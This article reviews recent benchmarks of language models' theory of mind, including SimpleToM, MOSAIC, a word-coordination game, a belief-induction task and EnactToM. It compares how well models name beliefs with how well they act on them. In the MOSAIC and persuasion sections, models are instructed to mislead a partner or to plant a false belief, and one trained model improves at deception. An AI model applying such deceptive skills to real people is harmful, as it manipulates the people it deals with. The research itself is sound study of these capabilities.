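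The classic false-belief task already requires predicting where Maxi will look, so models can often predict an action from a belief. GPT-5 does very well when the story is familiar. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, it gave a probability of almost 100% to the container where Alice had left her violin, and almost none to the one that actually held it. Its errors about Mary may therefore come less from failing to predict an action from a belief than from failing to identify her beliefs as relevant in a story about crisps.

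### Missing or unused?

A model that names a belief but doesn't use it may be unable to work out what follows from the belief, or it may be able to but fail to do so. In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues tried to distinguish these two cases by giving models different kinds of help. Without help, Llama-3.1-8B named the character's mental state correctly in 99.4% of the SimpleToM stories but predicted her behaviour correctly in only 28.9%, a gap that its overall score of 51.5% doesn't show.

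One kind of help was a reminder of the character's mental state. Another was brief training. Before each test question, the researchers used a related question and its answer to adjust a small set of added parameters, which they reset afterwards. They also tried putting the related question and answer in the prompt, without training.

| Help given to Llama-3.1-8B | Behaviour predicted correctly |
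|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Training | 37.1% |
| Reminder | 63.2% |
| Related question and answer in the prompt | 66.0% |
| Reminder and training | 69.7% |

The reminder accounted for most of the improvement. Gu and colleagues had found the same with larger models when they reminded each one of its own answer to the first question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o rose from 49.5% to 82.8% on behaviour, but reached only 42.2% on judgement. Since the models had produced these answers themselves, much of the failure on behaviour looks like a failure to use an ability they already had.

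However, a reminder also signals that a fact is relevant, and working out what is relevant is a large part of understanding other people in everyday life. Someone who knows his friend is a vegetarian but serves her beef can't defend himself by saying he would have remembered if she had reminded him. The distinction between a missing ability and an unused one matters more to a developer, because changing the prompt may be enough to get a model to use an ability it already has.

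Other results suggest that some ability is missing too. Putting the related answer in the prompt improved Llama's predictions of behaviour but lowered its score on judgement from 26.2% to 14.0%. On DynToM, a benchmark that asks how mental states change over time, Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the characters' correct mental states, but Qwen2.5-7B still answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly and Llama 22.0%. They leave open whether the models lack the ability, which is reasonable because a different kind of help might still work.

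The size of the gap also depends on the method. Gu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmark and got 88.1% for mental states and 38.5% for behaviour, a gap of 50 percentage points instead of 70.

All three models in Saxena and colleagues' study have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems. But GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, still showed a gap on SimpleToM. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks than comparable models without reasoning, and that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did worse when made to reason for longer.

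### Guiding and misleading a partner

In Mary's story, the model still only predicts what she will do. *Belief Without Behavior*, from August 2026, introduced MOSAIC, a benchmark in which the model has to influence a partner. Two agents, both run by the same model, move around a virtual room with two similar boxes, one of which contains money. Only the first agent knows which one. Over ten rounds, the agents can walk, turn and change their facial expressions, and in every third round the second agent asks a question and the first answers. At the end, the box nearest to the second agent opens.

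In half of the trials the first agent should help its partner, and in the other half it should keep the partner from the money. The researchers also told it either to consider what its partner would think or simply to act on its own preferences. They scored each trial by whether it ended as theory predicts:

| First agent's aim | Considers what the partner will think? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
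| Help | Yes or no | Partner gets the money |
| Hinder | No | Partner gets the money, because the first agent walks towards it and gives it away |
| Hinder | Yes | Partner goes to the empty box |

This scoring has a weakness. In the second row, an agent that ignored its instructions and cleverly misled its partner would be marked as failing. An agent that always went to the same box could also be right about half the time, so the researchers measured that habit and the agents' signals separately.

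Over 200 trials with each model, no vision-language model both sent consistent signals and followed them. InternVL3.5-14B, for example, clearly moved and looked towards the money when it was helping, but its partner's choices were almost unrelated to these signals.

PCM-LLM, the only system that managed both, has a hand-built component for tracking beliefs. Its partner tended to follow the signals when the first agent gave the money away, and to end up at the wrong box when the first agent tried to deceive it. Training two InternVL models to copy PCM-LLM's actions made them worse at helping, though the smaller one became better at deception. Copying individual actions may not teach a model why a particular sequence misleads someone.

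The benchmark covers only open models with at most 15 billion parameters, and no people took part. The results are therefore evidence about small models in one unusual game, and don't show how GPT-5 or a person would do. The paper gives the number of models as 13 in one place and 16 in another, and lists 11 vision-language models by name.

### Choosing the same word

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, published in July, used a game with no movement or conversation at all. Two copies of a model each play someone with a profession, such as a tailor and a surgeon. They see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" in random order, and win if they choose the same one. What they should choose depends on who knows what:

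- **Both know each other's profession.** They should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- **Only the tailor knows the other's profession.** The surgeon has no reason to think of fabric, so the tailor should choose "scalpel". The surgeon knows that the tailor knows, and should choose it too.
- **Neither knows.** They should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either profession.

Fourteen models played 90 games each. Two players choosing at random would match in 25% of games, but both would choose the expected word in only about 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game of the first two kinds. Most of the other models did so in only 20% to 30% of the games in which one player knew more, usually because the better-informed player didn't account for what the other didn't know. When neither knew, most models almost always failed unless they were instructed to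 think about the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled.

In many failed games, the models' written reasoning correctly described what both players knew, but the models still chose different words. This gap between naming a belief and acting on it appeared in a game that takes a single move.

The strong result for Gemini 3.1 Pro needs some caution because the model also wrote the word lists, so it may have found the intended associations easier to see. The third condition is also open to dispute, since a tailor who knows nothing about his partner could notice that "stitches" links two of the other words and reasonably choose it. Without results from pairs of people, it is hard to say whether "bicycle" is the natural choice.

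### Changing what someone believes

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, from June 2026, reverses the Sally–Anne task by having the agent make Sally believe that the ball is in the basket when it isn't. The agent can let her see the ball go into the basket, send her out of the room, and then move the ball. More complicated tasks involve beliefs about beliefs, or up to three goals at once. Six models attempted 600 tasks, set in places such as a hotel, a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people did 15 tasks each by dragging objects and characters around a screen.

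The researchers also turned every task into a set of questions about a story in which the goal had already come about. To pass this version, a model had to answer all the questions correctly. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

| Model | Passed the question version | Brought about the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
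| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

A developer choosing among these four models by their answers would have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worst at the task itself, and rejected GPT-5, which did best by a wide margin and was the only model to outperform the human participants.

Acting is not always harder than answering questions. GPT-5 failed the question version of 102 tasks but brought about the belief in 74 of them. The researchers suggest that models trained as agents may handle a problem better when it requires action. Another possibility is that an agent can choose the simplest way to produce a belief, while the questions are about a story someone else has arranged.

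The human participants set a modest standard for comparison. They had to pass two easy tasks first, but they had no special training and little at stake. Their success rate varied less between settings than GPT-5's, so they may have relied more on a general method. The characters in the task always went where the agent sent them, whereas a real person might ask why they had to leave the room.

### Poor understanding or poor planning?

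An agent may understand its partner and still lose a game because it plans badly or can't control its body. Three of the models in MOSAIC failed to approach either box in more than half of their trials. Scoring them low on theory of mind for this would be like failing a child on the Sally–Anne task because she couldn't reach the basket to point at it.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed with this objection in mind. Groups of agents, usually two or three, do household tasks in a simulated home. Each agent can enter only certain rooms, knows things the others don't, and can send only a few messages. The researchers accepted a task only if agents completed it when all private information was shared. Without this check, about half of the tasks would have been impossible even with full information.

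They then tested seven models on a standard and a hard set of tasks. At the end of each attempt, they asked every agent what another agent knew, such as what state its partner thought the fridge was in.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions, standard | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
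| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise the hard tasks, where models answered many belief questions correctly but completed hardly any tasks, and no model completed any task in all three attempts. But the low completion rates partly result from how they made the tasks. An AI agent wrote the hard tasks from examples, 90% of which leading models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard tasks. The belief questions also seem to be easier in the hard set, since all four models answered more of them correctly than in the standard set. On the standard tasks, the two Gemini models did better at completing tasks than at answering belief questions, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both.

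The screening answers the objection about control, because the agents could do the physical work. It only partly answers the objection about planning, because when everyone knows everything, nobody has to decide whom to tell first or how to use the last message. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to the way agents handled what others knew. In one, the only agent that knew which table to use sent its first message to someone it couldn't reach, then sent irrelevant information to the partner it could reach. That agent may not have considered what its partner needed to know, or it may have planned its messages carelessly.

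Poor planning can't explain every failure in these studies. SimpleToM requires no plan, only a choice between two things Mary might do, and GPT-5 still often chose wrongly. To find the cause of a failure in a longer task, a tester could tell the agent what its partner believes and change nothing else. If the agent then succeeds, it had probably failed to work out the belief or to take it into account. If it still fails, as Llama 3 sometimes did even when told its partner's next move, planning or control is at least part of the problem, and getting better at stories about other minds would do little to fix it.
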